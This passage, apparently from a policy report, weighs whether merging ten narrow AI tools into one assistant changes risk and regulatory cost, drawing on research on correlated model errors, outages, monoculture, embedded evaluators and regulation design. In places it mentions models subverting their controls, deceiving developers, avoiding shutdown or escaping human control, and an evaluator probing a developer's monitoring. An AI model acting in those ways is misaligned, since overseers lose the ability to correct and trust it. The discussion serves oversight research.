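| N^1.5 | 0.104 | 0.316 | 3.0 times less often |
| N² | 0.109 | 1.000 | 9.2 times less often |

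The top row matters most to a firm that is harmed mainly by having any incident, whatever its size, because of the reports and apologies that follow. That firm should prefer one very bad year per century to one bad year per decade. The bottom row matters most to customers who rely on several of the tools and have no fallback.

### Whether a shared model fails less often

There are good reasons to expect a shared model to fail less. A developer with thousands of customers can spend far more on testing than a firm that sells one exam scorer. Its customers also find faults sooner, and one repair reaches every product. A direct test would compare narrow tools with general models in the same jobs over several years. The available evidence is less direct, and none of it shows a difference close to a factor of nine.

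In two tests, moving everything to the best model would have reduced errors, but by less than half. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The best model made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than the average one. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models got 9.5 per cent of the questions wrong, against 15.7 per cent for a majority vote of all 15. Both tests compared only general models, so they don't show how a specialised exam scorer would do.

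The evidence on repair is mixed. On 25 July 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), an incompatible configuration update disrupted an internal service that handled logins and other basic functions. Errors rose in ChatGPT, the company's coding agent Codex and the API through which other firms call its models. The two periods of disruption lasted 51 and 34 minutes, and everything was working again within three hours of the start. A small software firm might not notice or fix a fault at two in the morning. But the incident shows the drawback of central updates, since one faulty change affected all these products at once.

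*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 took 72 per cent longer to bring under control than incidents in its other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, discovered 38.3 per cent of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent of the others. This is partly because the AI services were new, and nearly half were still in development or preview. Because the study compares them with ordinary cloud software rather than narrow AI tools, it is mainly evidence against the assumption that a large supplier will always repair its AI quickly.

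Outages haven't become rarer as the suppliers have grown, either. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, analyzed American users' complaints about AI apps. Ookla counted the days on which complaints about an app exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four major apps, the total rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so the rise may reflect Anthropic's difficulty keeping up with demand more than a general decline in reliability.

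A supplier's incentive to prevent harm may also weaken once its customers depend on it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how this could happen. Customers who cannot easily leave gain less from discovering problems, so they monitor less. The supplier is then less likely to face a penalty and spends less on preventing harm. In a worked example, the probability of harm is 37 per cent when switching is very costly and 27 per cent when it is fairly cheap. These figures depend on parameters chosen for illustration, but the mechanism could offset some of the benefit of a larger testing budget.

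### Outages at several suppliers at once

A firm that had spread its tools over two or three suppliers to protect itself from outages would have been less protected than expected on 3 September 2026. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* describes how ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of each other that day, while Google reported no outage of Gemini. OpenAI's incident lasted from 14:58 to 16:55 UTC and the longer of Anthropic's two from 13:26 to 16:16, so they overlapped for 78 minutes.

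The overlap appears unusual given the suppliers' own figures. Over the previous 90 days, ChatGPT had been unavailable 0.36 per cent of the time and Claude's website 0.6 per cent. If their outages were independent, both would be down at once for less than three minutes a quarter. At that rate, a 78-minute overlap would occur about once every seven years. Such overlaps are probably more common than this, because the published percentages average over many models and types of customer, and a partial outage may hardly change them. It is also easy to overestimate how surprising a coincidence is after it has happened.

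Nobody has established a common cause for the outages. OpenAI blamed "a routing error", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Some news outlets blamed a Microsoft data-centre region that all three services use, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's public incident history.

Shared infrastructure can cause outages. OpenAI (2026) reports that a network maintenance failure at one of its infrastructure providers disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the API over almost seven hours on 23 July. If two AI developers rent capacity from the same provider, a customer who pays both may still have a single point of failure, and is unlikely to find out before an outage.

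### Separate products with the same supplier

During the September outage, Duke University's IT office warned its users about ChatGPT, Codex and "other applications and services that rely on OpenAI models". Some of those applications presumably came from other companies and had their own names and contracts. Ten products that call the same model have much of the same weakness as one merged assistant, but a register that leaves out the underlying model, as China's does, would show them as ten separate products.

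To see how much of the risk comes from the supplier and how much from merging, suppose that half of each tool's 1 per cent chance of failure comes from the supplier's model. The other half comes from the tool's own interface, instructions and safeguards. With harm equal to N², the results are:

| Arrangement | Number of products | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tools on ten unrelated models | 10 | 0.11 |
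| Ten tools on one supplier's model | 10 | 0.55 |
| One merged assistant | 1 | 1.00 |

About half of the increase in risk comes from running all ten tools on one model, before the firm merges anything. If our firm already does this, merging the tools adds only the other half. The split is an assumption, and merging would matter less if the shared model accounted for more of the increase.

The calculation is the same if ten companies own the ten tools, but each company has little reason to notice the risk of a joint failure, because its own product still fails once a century. That risk falls mainly on customers who use several of the products and on the public.

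This kind of dependence predates today's general-purpose models. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 used the same résumé-screening service, as did eight of the ten largest federal agencies. Few employers could afford to build their own. Regulation may increase this dependence where it favours large suppliers. That may have happened after the GDPR, when Google's share of the market for website vendors grew. An employer that uses a narrow résumé screener can therefore depend on one supplier as much as an employer that uses a general assistant.

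### Different models, same mistakes

Mistakes by tools on separate models are not independent, although the comparison so far has assumed they are. Outages may be roughly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

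Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even across companies. In the more recent Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong still chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

Kohli's nine models came from seven families, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a standard formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. The nine models were therefore worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

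The same correction applies to the ten tools. If the failures of any two have correlation φ, the variance of N is 0.099 × (1 + 9φ) instead of 0.099. At φ = 0.39, expected harm from the separate tools rises from 0.109 to 0.46, and a shared model only has to fail 2.2 times less often to match it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If tool failures were correlated at 0.77, a shared model would match the separate tools by failing 1.3 times less often.

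These correlations come from models that all did the same task, but our firm's tools do ten different tasks. An exam scorer and a loan tool may have little in common if each has its own small model and data. The factor for our firm could therefore be from about one to nine, depending on how similar the separate models are and whether the failure is a mistake or an outage.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, although the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and some of the problems may have been too hard for any model at the time. But if the main danger is that every model fails at once, a buyer who checks only whether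 two models tend to err together will underestimate it.

Buying from different suppliers does little to prevent shared mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The correlation between the two models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they came from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

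Their formula explains why. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A lower ρ shrinks only the correlation term, which made up about half of the total in their data. A less accurate partner can cancel the gain by raising p₂.

Choosing models by a better measure of difference than the supplier's name reduces errors somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models write by checking how well their answers to the same prompts compress together. Groups of five models that differed most on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups, though their failures were still far from independent.

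### The same people rejected everywhere

In an algorithmic monoculture, many organisations use the same model to judge people, so its mistakes can fall on the same people repeatedly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can also harm the organisations, using a mathematical model in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

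If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would judge the candidates independently and might pick a strong one whom the algorithm had underrated. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the evaluator, this independence helps more than the extra accuracy, so the second firm does better with its own evaluator. Past a certain level of accuracy, each firm prefers the algorithm whatever the other does. But each firm also does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves the best candidate behind more often. Just past that level, both firms therefore choose the algorithm and hire worse people on average than if neither had used it.

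The result does not depend on an outage or sudden shock, but it holds only over a limited range, because both firms are better off sharing the algorithm if it is accurate enough. The result also concerns competitors who use the same tool for the same decision, so it is an argument about supplier concentration. A firm that merges its exam scorer with its loan tool does not create this problem.

Kim and colleagues used real résumés and job descriptions to test the effect on applicants. In their simulation, each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When the employers used various language models, about 20 per cent got none. If all 20 used one model for the same job, the figure would be 75 per cent, because they would all interview the same quarter. Using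 different suppliers therefore prevented most of the exclusion, even though their models shared errors. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job.

Not every interview leads to a job, however. When Kim and colleagues let each employer hire one person and each applicant accept one offer, applicants who found work got better matches on average under the shared model. Applicants the model ranked highly received several offers and could choose the employer they liked best. Employers did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best with the latest model from each company.

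*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) goes further and questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systematic exclusion at all. Hiring gives this view some support, because if employers fill the same number of jobs either way, a shared model changes who goes without work more than how many people do. The argument is weaker for decisions without a fixed number of places. A lender that wrongly rejects a borrower does not have to lend to someone else instead, so if every lender makes the same mistake, the borrower gets no loan.

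The research closest to our firm's situation concerns models that do different tasks. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided how often every model fails the same person by how often this would happen if the failures were independent. For example, if two models each fail 10 per cent of people independently, both would fail the same 1 per cent. If both actually fail 3 per cent, the ratio is 3.

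One experiment used US census data to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. With some exceptions, the ratio was higher when the three models learned from the same people's records than when each had different records. In a similar experiment on German credit data, sharing records left the average error rates almost unchanged, so a firm that checked only each tool's accuracy would have missed the effect.

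Sharing a general-purpose model had less predictable results. Models trained from scratch to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities failed on the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the small dataset, and that the shared model's much broader training helped the adapted models avoid them. This suggests that tools built on one model don't necessarily fail the same people.

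For both images and text, failures also overlapped more when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they fine-tuned the whole model for each task. If this also holds for current models, our firm could reduce the overlap in its tools' failures by fine-tuning a separate copy for each one, even though all ten would still come from one supplier. In China, doing so would most likely disqualify it from the lighter registration route.

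## Oversight of fewer, broader systems and the design of rules

Fewer, broader systems could make supervision easier. If ten tools are built on one model, they can share its faults, and an inspector only has to find a shared fault once. But supervision could also become shallower, because the number of uses that need checking stays the same.

An inspector's workload follows the same formula as our firm's compliance costs. In the earlier example based on BSI's prices, with two days of work per system and one per purpose, ten separate tools take 30 days and one merged assistant takes 12. If the regulator still spends 30 days on the assistant, each purpose gets up to 2.8 days of attention instead of one. But if the regulator budgets a flat three days per system, only one day remains for all ten purposes. Merging improves supervision only if staffing depends on the number of purposes rather than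 the number of systems.

### Deeper access to fewer developers

When there are only a few developers to supervise, outsiders can get to know each one well. This is important because tests of a finished model miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Evaluators can examine both kinds of risk only from inside the company.

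In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. The company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Outside evaluators will instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood with Employee-Level Access* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. It compares the researchers to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks.

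People with this kind of access can find real problems. METR reports that in an earlier exercise, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms are narrower. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls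 the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), although he welcomes the choice of assessors.

This work takes a lot of skilled labour, so it can be done in depth only in a market with few developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews. That is about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. The same effort would take one person about five years for ten leading developers, and more than 650 years for the 1,245 generative AI services on China's filing register.

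The public sees much less evidence than the evaluators do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report. The work began in August, before the company announced its narrower redaction terms, so later reports may disclose more.

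A British parliamentary committee then asked for the unredacted text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

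*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its examiner. A law could give evaluators a right of access, but it could not quickly increase the number of people able to do the work.

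None of this access depends on our firm merging its tools. METR can examine Anthropic's models whether our firm uses one of them to build ten tools or a single assistant. The benefit comes from many firms relying on a few model suppliers, so it gives a regulator no reason to want our firm's tools merged. A school also won't learn from METR's work whether the exam scorer marks down second-language writers.

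### What a broad system makes harder to check

That requires testing the product in its actual use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why this is easier with a narrow tool. Because its developer trained it for a particular task, evaluators know what to measure and what kind of input to expect, and other evaluators can repeat the test and compare results.

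A general-purpose model has no single task, so there is no single standard for judging its performance. Evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that are little like the work people give the model. The model can also behave quite differently once a customer fine-tunes it or writes new instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules for the model as a whole tend to be broad but shallow. Hiring, legal drafting and children's stories raise such different concerns that a rule covering all of them can address little beyond technical features, such as the amount of computation used in training.

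This is a good reason not to replace product tests with model tests. It is a weaker objection to merging, because an assistant with ten stated purposes can be tested separately for each, as Aidoc's software was for each of its eleven conditions. But if the seller offers an assistant for any purpose, the evaluator has no list of purposes to test.

Updates are a harder problem, because when a supplier replaces the model behind a merged assistant, the test results for all ten purposes go out of date at once. Until the inspector has repeated all ten checks, the firm must either delay the update or run ten services on outdated test results. With separate tools, the firm could update the meeting scheduler first and the loan tool last, even if both use the same supplier.

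Enforcement is also harder when one system serves many purposes. A regulator can order a faulty standalone exam scorer off the market, and teachers will mark by hand for a while. If the scorer is part of an assistant, the same order would also remove nine other functions that may work well, so the regulator may hesitate to issue it. A power to suspend a single purpose would solve this, provided the firm has built the assistant so that it can switch off one function without affecting the others.

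### When a weak safety rule lowers safety

Rules can also change how much companies invest in safety in the first place. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical model of two firms. A generalist makes a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it to a particular use. The generalist moves first and raises safety from zero to β₀. The specialist then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue. Their profits are:

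- for the generalist, δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- for the specialist, (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the generalist's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm. Because of the squared terms, each further improvement costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and that the firms split revenue equally. With no rule, the generalist raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5.

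Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which is less than the market already delivers. If the generalist invests nothing, the specialist has to meet the requirement alone. That costs it 0.16, which is less than its 0.2 share of revenue, so it still prefers complying to leaving the market. The generalist also receives 0.2 without spending anything, more than the 0.188 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

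Without the rule, doing nothing would not have been worthwhile for the generalist, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 and the generalist would have earned only 0.125. The minimum guarantees the generalist that the specialist will do the work.

The table applies the same formulas to other rules, with revenue still split equally.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
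|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety below its original level. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful minimum exists for every revenue split that gives both firms a share. The range of harmful minimums is narrower when the specialist keeps most of the revenue.

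However, the loss of safety can be very small. In the paper's example, the minimum safety level is 0.49, and the firms agree on the split that maximises their joint profit once they know the rule. The generalist's share rises to about 88 per cent, and it contributes 0.245 to safety, almost as much as before. Safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, while the specialist's profit falls to zero. The weak rule's main effect here is to move money from the specialist to the generalist.

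### Regulating both firms

When the regulator sets minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did with no rule. The firms could have agreed on those levels, but the specialist moves last and would gain by stopping short of its agreed level. The generalist knows this, so it would not rely on the agreement unless regulation enforced it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split giving both firms some revenue, setting both minimums slightly above the unregulated levels makes both firms better off.

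In the table, a minimum of 1 for the specialist alone produces just as much safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. Adding a minimum for the generalist in this example changes who pays and helps the specialist stay in business. That matters for supplier concentration because a specialist that can't make a profit may close or resell another company's general product.

Without regulation, a single company that made both the model and the product would choose exactly these levels, because it would keep all the revenue from its work on safety. This is an argument for letting model developers sell finished products, but not for merging our firm's ten tools, since the firm would still buy the model from another company.

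The backfiring result depends on customers paying more for safer systems. If they don't, neither firm invests in safety without a rule, so safety starts at zero and no minimum can lower it. An employer who buys a CV ranker may care little about mistakes that harm rejected applicants. If so, a weak rule is unlikely to backfire, because developers were making little voluntary safety effort that it could reduce.

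The result also requires the specialist to be able to do the generalist's safety work. Our firm can check an exam scorer's marks and restrict what teachers ask it to do. But the firm probably can't remove a tendency to deceive from a model it rents over the internet, so the supplier couldn't leave that job to the firm.

The simplest version also leaves out the supplier's other customers. A supplier that cut its investment because exam scorers face a weak rule would also make its model less attractive to thousands of unregulated buyers. Having several specialists doesn't remove the effect by itself. In a simulation with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a safety minimum for specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three uses, though the rule applied to all three.

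EU law regulates both kinds of firm. Whether its duties on high-risk systems are "weak" in the theory's sense depends on how safe the products would be without them, which nobody has measured.

### Seven designs and the incentive to merge

A regulator that wants to avoid pushing firms towards merged products has several options. They differ in how they affect the saving of up to 9S that our firm could make by merging ten regulated tools.

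| Rule design | Effect on the saving from merging |
|---|---|
| Charge for each purpose | Removes the part that comes from fees |
| Let products reuse evidence about an approved model | Leaves only the part of S specific to each product |
| Require a firm-level quality system instead of product files | Removes it |
| Limit which uses may share a file | Allows it only for related tools |
| Exempt narrow tasks | Can turn it into an extra cost |
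| Treat a model family as one unit | Removes the saving on model files, but not on product files |
| Regulate the developer | Removes it only if product rules go too |

If the FDA charged by condition, Aidoc's submission for eleven conditions would have cost as much as eleven submissions. But purposes are hard to count, because one seller might describe "candidate assessment" as a single purpose while a competitor lists interviews, tests and CVs separately. A regulator could publish a fixed list, like the 25 sensitive uses in the EU's Annex III, although some entries cover several quite different tasks. A flat charge per purpose would also overcharge products whose purposes share test data, as Aidoc's do. Billing for the hours reviewers spend would avoid this overcharging.

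Reusing evidence can save a lot of repeated work. Suppose that, in the example with two days of work per system, a day and a half concerns the underlying model. If our firm can prepare that part once for all ten tools, merging the tools into one system saves 4.5 days instead of 18. China's lighter route for apps built on approved models works in a similar way.

Evidence about a model doesn't show how well a particular product works, for the reasons Wang and colleagues give. The regulator could therefore limit reuse to facts that stay the same across products, such as the sources of the training data or the security of the model's weights. A second objection is that developers of approved models gain an advantage over new suppliers. That advantage would be smaller if a firm could also get a small specialised model approved, and if fine-tuning an approved model required new evidence only about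 what had changed, instead of the full filing China most likely requires.

Under a firm-level quality system, a firm would pay the same to comply for ten tools as for one. The main objection, which the FDA gave when it refused Harrison.ai's petition, is that a firm that has produced a good product may still produce a bad one. Inspectors could test a sample of products after sale, but they would find some faults only after people had used the products. The cost of a quality system is also hardest on small firms.

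### Limits on bundling and exemptions for narrow tools

A limit on bundling, like the FDA's, lets products share a file only when reviewers can assess them together efficiently. Someone must decide which products are related, which takes time and leads to disputes. Reviewers working from separate files can also miss problems that appear only when the uses are combined, such as the total number of false alerts when eleven detectors run on the same scan. The regulator could require one more file on how the uses interact. The firm could still sell a merged assistant, but would pay for each purpose and for g(n), the extra checking that merging requires.

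An exemption for narrow tasks, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, goes further by making it cheaper to keep a tool narrow. Firms may respond by describing broad tools as narrow ones or by splitting a regulated tool into exempt pieces, which the EU tries to prevent in its draft guidelines.

How the law defines the exemption also matters. Wang and colleagues report that when EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce similar traits with comparable or greater risks. Exempting AI models below a certain size would encourage the same kind of substitution. A test of how much the tool affects the decision is harder to administer but also harder to avoid with a technical change.

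Exemptions can affect similar companies differently. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines an exemption for open-source models. In its theoretical model, the quality of a developer's existing model determines whether the developer responds more to a stricter definition of "open" or to a larger penalty. A regulator would therefore find it hard to set one threshold that gives every developer the intended incentive.

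### Model families

If our firm fine-tunes ten copies of one model for its ten tools, a rule that requires a file for every model makes it prepare ten very similar files. It could avoid nine of them by using one unmodified model for everything. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" where models are this similar. Requiring one file per family would remove the extra paperwork for specialising. It might also reduce joint failures, if separately fine-tuned copies fail on the same people less often than one shared model does.

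The objection is that closely related models don't always behave alike. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and note that modest further training can substantially change what a capable model can do, but they leave open how to handle such cases. A regulator could ask for full documentation of the original model and a short test report on each modified copy, though it would still have to decide how much change makes a copy a new model.

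Developers could also manipulate the boundary of a family. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but Casper and colleagues point out that this figure excluded the cost of R1, a stronger model used to help train V3. A rule based on a family's development cost needs to include the cost of any models used to help train the family's members.

### Regulating the developer

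A rule that applies to developers rather than to individual models avoids most of these boundary problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes regulating companies that spend a large amount on developing advanced general AI, and its sample text sets the threshold at $1 billion a year. Such a company might have to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it has found in its models and the precautions it has taken. It would gain nothing by merging two models or calling a new model an update, because its duties would not depend on where one model ends and the next begins.

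The proposal also covers risks that documentation on a single model would miss. An insider might sabotage a company's safety tests, or a foreign government might steal its methods. A powerful model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons might work with a weaker one that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure inside the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drugmaker's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, so rules for individual drugs make more sense.

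They reject two alternatives as the main basis for regulating frontier AI. Thresholds based on training computation may miss small models with strong abilities, such as OpenAI's o1-mini in 2024. Rules based on how a model is used can apply too broadly. Under a bill that Texas considered in 2025, they argue, an employer might have needed an impact assessment to draft a job description with a language model.

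One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious among the few firms at the frontier, of which they count five to ten in the United States.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies below the threshold. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules in that case, because their newest models would bring new risks. But they admit they have no very good answer for the systems behind the frontier.

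The proposal's main limitation for our firm is that it excludes narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. If the EU adopted it alongside the high-risk duties, our firm would still pay S for every regulated tool. If the EU adopted it in place of those duties, our firm would no longer have an incentive to merge, but it would also no longer be required to test the exam scorer.

Wang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They would base rules on what a system is used for and what harm it causes, with technical thresholds only as a last resort. The two proposals conflict less than they appear to, because they mainly address different harms. For example, a lender can test whether a loan tool treats applicants fairly, but not whether the model behind the tool learned to deceive its developer during training.

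A law that combined developer rules with a test for each sensitive use would cost our firm about 10U, whether it sold ten tools or one assistant. It would also leave a gap, because nobody would have to examine the assistant as a whole. An inspector could approve the exam scorer and the hiring tool separately without checking whether a pupil's marks could reach an employer. The law would need to require that check whenever a firm combines regulated uses, and that firm would pay for it.

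## What merging means for the case for narrow AI

Some writers on AI safety argue that many limited tools are safer than one broad system. If they are right, a compliance cost that leads our firm to merge its ten tools makes AI less safe. But they give different reasons, partly because "narrow" can refer to any of three properties:

- Scope is the range of tasks a system is for.
- Autonomy is how much it does without a person approving each step.
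- Capability is how well it can perform tasks, including ones that nobody sells it for.

A share-trading program and an exam scorer that suggests marks to a teacher both have a narrow scope, but the trading program has a lot of autonomy and the scorer has very little. If the scorer runs on a leading general-purpose model, though, that model could also write software or explain how viruses spread.

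### Drexler's bounded tasks

Researchers used to picture very advanced AI mostly as a single agent with its own goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task such as translation or engineering design. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones when people needed them. Together they could do whatever a general agent could do.

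Drexler's example of a safe service is a translation system with more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person has. It needs that knowledge to translate well. It is safe because its task is limited, not because its knowledge is. It receives a text, produces a translation, and then the job is finished. If developers train the system for quality and efficiency, it will spend its computation on translating. Gathering resources or avoiding being switched off, which worry researchers about agents with open-ended goals, would not help with that task. Drexler also separates development from use. A finished service does not rewrite itself, so its developer can test it at length before release.

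The proposal therefore restricts scope, including how long a task lasts and what resources it uses, but not capability. It even allows agents, as long as their tasks are bounded.

### Aguirre's combination and Bengio's broad non-agent

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) is concerned with systems that combine high autonomy, generality (broad scope) and intelligence (capability). He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and he wants governments to stop companies from building it. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, under supervision that depends on the risk. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but narrow, so it counts as a tool.

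A system can also be broad and capable without being an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called "Scientist AI". One part proposes explanations for what people have observed, and another uses those explanations to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It could answer questions about medicine, law or physics, but it would have no lasting goals and no way to act except by giving probabilities.

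Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the means to act before it can escape human control, so removing any one of them prevents most such risks. Their design removes the goals and tightly restricts the means. But the design is a research plan, and an assistant our firm could buy today would not have these properties. Developers usually train language models to follow instructions and earn rewards, which makes them more goal-directed.

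### The ten tools under each proposal

Drexler does not propose a law. Under his model, our firm would keep its ten tools and perhaps add a program that sends each request to the right one. A per-system cost penalises this design. If regulators counted each tool and the routing program as separate systems, the firm would pay 11S, compared with S for one assistant. The penalty is smaller where regulators treat connected tools as one system, as the EU's draft guidelines do for tools that feed into the same decision.

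Aguirre's proposal would make some kinds of merging more expensive. The appendices to *Keep the Future Human* sort AI systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have in strong form. If regulators classified products rather than the models inside them, our firm's options would probably fall into these tiers:

| Product | Strong properties | Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
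| Exam scorer that suggests marks | Intelligence | 1 | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk |
| Assistant for ten tasks that only advises | Intelligence, generality | 2 | Registration, an approved safety case and independent audits |
| The same assistant acting by itself | All three | 3 | Approval before training, stronger safety guarantees and an off switch that nobody can remove |

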